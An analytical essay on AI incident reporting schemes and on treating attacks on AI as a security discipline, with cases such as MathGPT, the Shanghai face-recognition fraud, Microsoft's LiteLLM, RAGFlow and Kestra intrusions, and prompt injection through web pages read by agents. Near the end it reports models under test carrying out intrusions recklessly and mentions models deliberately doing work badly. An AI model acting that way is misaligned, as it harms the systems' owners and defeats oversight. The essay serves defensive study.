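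California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition is narrow, covering mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The bank in the example would not have to report its leak, and the 2026 intrusions by models under test may well not be covered either, if nobody was hurt. The state keeps the reports out of public records and is to publish anonymised summaries, so a compulsory system can also rely on confidentiality.

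In July 2025, the European Union and China were the only jurisdictions with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models it classifies as riskiest to report serious incidents. It also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For now, these two mandates don't require most of the ordinary businesses that Liaghati hoped to hear from to report AI incidents, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may still apply.

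*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reports. Turri proposes a compulsory federal database alongside a channel for anonymous submissions. Combining the two approaches seems the best answer to the objections above. A legal duty to report could produce fairly complete counts of the worst incidents, while a confidential scheme could collect near misses and the awkward details that companies would leave out of an official notice. SAFE may fall somewhere between the two. Joining would be voluntary, but Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that members would have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records.

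### Room for several schemes

Liaghati told IT Brew that the bill, MITRE's scheme and the other efforts all had "a place in the larger landscape", because there were enough problems for everybody to work on different pieces.

She is right about schemes that do different jobs, because a regulator, a public database and a confidential exchange each need different information from the bank. But there are already many schemes. In slides for the NIST workshop, McGregor counted about 23 organisations in incident reporting alone. Zhu and colleagues found that reporting channels were hard to find and did not pass reports to one another. A researcher whose attack works on a dozen companies' models might spend a day or more filling in forms. FLARE-AI is meant to turn one submission into a report for all of them, although in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.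 Another set of slides from the NIST workshop describes a draft international standard that would specify the data AI incident reports should contain. Its drafters have examined ATLAS among other models.

Common formats would not help much with the overlap between SAFE and MITRE's initiative, which would both ask companies to describe their AI security failures confidentially so that others can learn from them. A bank's lawyers might agree to that once, but they are less likely to agree twice. If the reports are split between two closed databases, neither group of members will see all of them.

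## Her case for treating attacks on AI as a security discipline

Liaghati thinks much of the work of acting on incident reports belongs to companies' existing security teams, provided those teams join AI projects at the beginning and bring in people from other fields. She makes this argument most fully in an interview that The Secure Developer published on 30 October 2023.

### Computer security's early mistakes

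"This is literally cyber security all over again," she said on The Secure Developer. Organisations once built digital systems without much thought for attackers, and changed their designs only after a few famous disasters. She mentioned "the worm attack on the internet", presumably the Morris worm of 1988. Earlier in 2023, in an interview for DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance 'exploratory teams'*, she compared the state of AI to that of cybersecurity 20 or 30 years before. She thought there was still a "proactive window" to do better before AI spread through systems where failures would be serious.

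Liaghati said that in many real attacks the model works as designed, and the weakness is in how it has been connected to other systems. Her example is MathGPT, a website that answered maths questions by having a GPT model turn them into computer code and then running the code. A friendly hacker showed that a user could ask for a computation that never ended, which brought the site down for a couple of days. The hacker could also reach the key that gave the site access to GPT, which a criminal could have used to run up charges. The model had done what the user asked, but the site had made the mistake of running the resulting code without limits.

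She says much the same about the Shanghai tax fraud, where it "wasn't even the facial recognition system failing". This is harder to accept, since she also says the crude videos were enough to fool the system, and ATLAS lists the case under Evade AI Model. Her point holds only in a narrower sense. The software may have matched the faces correctly, but the tax office was wrong to treat a match as proof that a living person was there.

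Some weaknesses lie in the model itself, and she said "you can't just patch these bugs". A model may be vulnerable in every use or only in some, such as handling health data. Its owners may have to return to the design stage and retrain it.

These two steps of the argument apply to different attacks. A time limit and a better-protected key would have helped MathGPT without any retraining. If attackers mostly exploit bad connections, most of what they exploit can be fixed in fairly ordinary ways, and the flaws that can't be patched are mainly a future concern. But both steps support her conclusion that security has to start at the design stage, because what a model may connect to is also a design decision, and one that is hard to reverse once a product depends on it.

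AI developers can't also become experts in social bias or in how people will misuse a product, so she would involve not only security engineers but also psychologists, designers who study users, and people from groups that are scarce in both AI and cybersecurity, including women and minorities. Her evidence is mostly MITRE's experience with the organisations it works with, and she admitted that none of them had a perfect model for doing this. The tax fraud still illustrates the case for varied expertise, because a fraud investigator might well have asked what would happen if somebody held up a video.

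### Have the easy routes closed?

In 2023, Liaghati said, the "low-hanging fruit" worked so well that attackers had little need for the methods researchers liked to discuss, such as glasses with a pattern that confuses a camera. She expected that once companies had secured the simple things, attackers would turn to more sophisticated methods that are harder to detect and prevent.

Three years later, attackers can still get in by easy routes. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (August 2026) describes break-ins at three kinds of software that companies put around their models. One was LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to the firms that supply its models, and that holds the keys to the company's accounts with those firms. The attackers probably got in through a gateway exposed to the internet, by combining two publicly known flaws. They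 copied keys and passwords, used one of the passwords to get into the gateway's database, and gave themselves a way back in. They also used the machine to mine cryptocurrency, after removing traces of rival miners.

The second target was RAGFlow, which helps models draw on a company's documents. The attackers changed the software so that it would send them any new key that staff entered. The third was Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. The attackers probably bypassed its login and then had it run their own tasks. None of the three attacks required misleading a model.

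Three cases chosen by a company that sells security products can't show what is typical, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The security company Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, tried to steal passwords and keys, and attempted prompt injection without being able to see its results. Decoys attract people looking for easy targets, so Wiz could learn little from them about a patient attack on a well-defended company, but they do show that attackers still find easy targets worth looking for.

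In 2025 Trend Micro, another security company, found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which store packaged software, and 70% of them let outsiders make changes. It also counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. When Liaghati spoke at NIST that September, her examples of recent malicious attacks still included some on the systems that host AI, which are "not part of the actual model".

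Even so, attacks have become more sophisticated. Assured (2026) reports that somebody planted a backdoor in official releases of LiteLLM, so companies could have installed it themselves as a routine update. The malicious code stole passwords and keys, tried to spread to other machines and gave the attackers lasting access. Such attackers used to rely more on throwaway packages whose names resembled those of real ones. The intruders in Microsoft's cases had also studied their targets and knew which of LiteLLM's database tables held the keys.

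Liaghati was right that attacks would grow more sophisticated, but apparently wrong about why. Attackers got better at ordinary intrusion before companies had closed the easy routes, because AI software had become a valuable target and perhaps because better tools made the work easier. Microsoft noticed that several of the malicious programs looked AI-assisted, but drew no conclusion about who or what wrote them. None of the three cases involved the subtler attacks on models that she had in mind.

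This is good evidence for the rest of her argument. Microsoft advises installing updates, keeping management pages off the internet, and giving each team its own key with a spending limit. A competent security team would recognise all these measures, and a spending limit would also have protected MathGPT.

### What the discipline consists of

The main method is red teaming. In 2023 Liaghati said that using a red team was often the only way to learn how a system was vulnerable. Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies had their own red teams. Large companies in other industries, such as Walmart, were more likely to hire outsiders or try open-source tools.

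MITRE and Microsoft released Arsenal in 2023 for organisations without a full red team. It is an add-on for Caldera, MITRE's free platform for threat emulation, which means imitating a known attacker's methods to see whether the defences detect them. Arsenal adds some of the techniques in ATLAS, so a security team can test a model with a tool it may already use for the rest of the network. MITRE built it on Microsoft's Counterfit, which uses IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Liaghati called it early-stage work. The IBM and Microsoft tools concentrate on attacking models, so Arsenal is strongest where attackers have been least active. A team that tested only its model would not have found the open gateways in Microsoft's cases.

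Security teams also depend on two public lists. CVE gives each known flaw in a particular product a number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about and whether they have fixed it. CWE describes the general kinds of weakness that lead to such flaws. Liaghati and Baker reported in 2024 that MITRE was helping to work out which AI vulnerabilities belong in CVE. CWE's maintainers had already added an entry for software that fails to check a generative model's output. They had also added prompt injection as an example of command injection, an old weakness in which a program passes on text from an outsider and another part of the system runs it as a command.

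That classification illustrates Liaghati's argument by treating a new attack as a case of an old mistake. But the comparison is imperfect, because programmers can usually prevent command injection by keeping commands separate from data. A language model takes in its instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and nobody has an equally dependable way to separate them. The lists work well for the flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra, which have CVE numbers that a company can look up. They are less useful when the weakness is a model's general tendency to follow instructions, because there may be no corrected version to install.

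The discipline also includes rehearsal. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts at a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour exercise, in which they worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it. CISA used the results in preparing a playbook for real incidents. Liaghati took part, according to the show notes for her interview on Resilient Cyber (2024). CISA does not name MITRE among the participants, but its list is incomplete. Joseph Lucas, in *Thoughts*, called the exercise valuable but said "information sharing" was too broad a goal. He wanted each organisation to say what it lacked and what it would gain from others. For example, a bank needs to know which attacks are reaching other banks, while the company that supplies its model needs the details of the flaw.

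Liaghati took the same programme to NATO. In March 2023 she and her MITRE colleague Keith Manville began leading a one-year exploratory team on threats to the alliance's AI-enabled systems. They used ATLAS cases to show members what attacks on NATO's own uses of AI might look like. An early priority was a safer way to share warnings. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google had said they couldn't simply call a rival about a flaw that probably affected both companies. The exploratory team was supposed to lead to a research task group, a more formal three-year arrangement, and one started in May 2024, according to Liaghati and Baker's slides.

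### What she asks of companies and governments

Most of Liaghati's requests to companies follow from the argument. She asked them to involve security staff from the start, look for new risks throughout a system's life, and attack the system themselves before somebody else does. She and Baker also asked companies to send ATLAS their case studies and defences, and to help test MITRE's system for reporting vulnerabilities in models.

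She asks governments to be deliberate about where they use AI, and to share data with companies and with each other. In *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* (Trifiletti), she says governments understand that industry will make most of the major advances, and that "the community is only as strong as its weakest link". In these interviews she relies on shared interest and does not call for compulsory security standards. That may be too hopeful, because the owner of an exposed gateway bears only part of the damage when criminals use stolen keys and machines to attack someone else.

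Liaghati also argues that security can speed up adoption. She told Trifiletti to imagine a military officer who has an AI tool but doesn't fully understand it. Under pressure, the officer may well go back to older methods. Evidence that the tool is secure and reliable would make the officer more likely to use it. On The Secure Developer, she extended the point to company leaders and the public.

She said she expected this "in some cases" and gave no figures. Her claim is most convincing for armed forces, hospitals and banks, where somebody has the authority to refuse a system they don't trust. A start-up can release a product first and deal with security later, so the claim is less convincing there. OpenClaw gained users quickly despite its weaknesses.

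### Does the model itself need to be stronger?

A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily trick into a wrong answer. Much academic work on adversarial machine learning is about building such models. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies shouldn't try to build them. Edward Raff and Andrew Farris worked at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Michel Benaroch at Syracuse University.

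Their reasoning is about cost. Robust models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose that a normal model has accuracy *A*, that a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust version loses *z* in accuracy. Suppose also that every attack on the normal model succeeds, that none succeeds on the robust one, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving training costs aside, the robust model is worth having only if

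*z* < *A* × *p*

If a model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as the three researchers acknowledge. A bank might recover a loan that it made by mistake to an honest customer, but not one that a criminal has moved abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose almost nine points under their equation. Nobody has good figures for *p*. Raff and colleagues chose their values by judgement, and ATLAS can't supply better ones.

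They then looked for cheaper protection. A company can make people register before they use a model, check a random sample of its answers by hand, or sign its training data so that tampering can be detected. They tested the idea on eight cases, mostly from ATLAS and including the tax fraud, and concluded that such measures could have been enough in most of them. Robust models were worth the cost mainly where attackers could study a model closely, either because they had already broken in and stolen it or because the company had to distribute it. The second condition applied to Cylance, an antivirus company whose product anyone could buy and take apart.

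Like the three researchers, Liaghati expects attackers to prefer the easier route and looks for protection in the whole system, not just the model. They differ in emphasis. She warns that some models will need retraining, while Raff and his colleagues would first require a company to show that nothing cheaper works.

AI agents weaken the Booz Allen argument somewhat. The calculation counts a successful attack as one wrong answer, but an agent that obeys hidden instructions may take many harmful actions. Requiring users to register also does little if the attacker only has to write a web page that the agent will read, as in one of the OpenClaw demonstrations. The cheaper protection would then have to be limits on what the agent can do, which is still closer to Liaghati's approach than to building a robust model.

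### Starting from research instead of incidents

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents. It updates a series that includes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST based the draft on an extensive review of the research literature, conversations with experts and its own research. The draft sorts attacks by criteria such as the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The public can comment until 18 December.

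The NIST draft overlaps with ATLAS, but it is built from the literature, so it can include attacks that no criminal has tried yet. This helps people who are designing a system or writing a standard. A security team with only a week would do better to start with the incidents in ATLAS. If a system will be in use for ten years, its designers would benefit from reading the NIST draft too.

### Harm without an attacker

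Alignment researchers ask whether a model's own goals and behaviour match what people intend. They object that a catalogue of attackers leaves out an important source of harm, the model itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* supports this objection. No outsider had tricked the models under test that carried out the 2026 intrusions, and Anthropic concluded that they had behaved recklessly. A security team that looked only for an adversary's aims and methods could have missed the problem.

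Liaghati's wider idea of AI assurance partly answers this concern. Her and Baker's slides list security as one of seven properties that a system should have. Another is safety, which they define as not endangering "human life, health, property, or the environment", whether or not anyone is attacking. The others are reliability, robustness, privacy, fairness and being understandable to the people who use it. A model that does damage on its own initiative is unsafe by this definition, so her scheme includes the alignment researchers' concern. But while ATLAS can suggest how an attacker might mislead a model, it provides no way to find out what the model will do when nobody misleads it.

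Some security measures work without an answer to that question. A properly sealed test environment contains a reckless model as well as one an attacker has taken over, and a key with a spending limit caps the bill in either case. Such measures do much less against a model that stays within its permissions but deliberately does its work badly. Catching this requires examining the work or the model itself, and a security team has no special skill at either.
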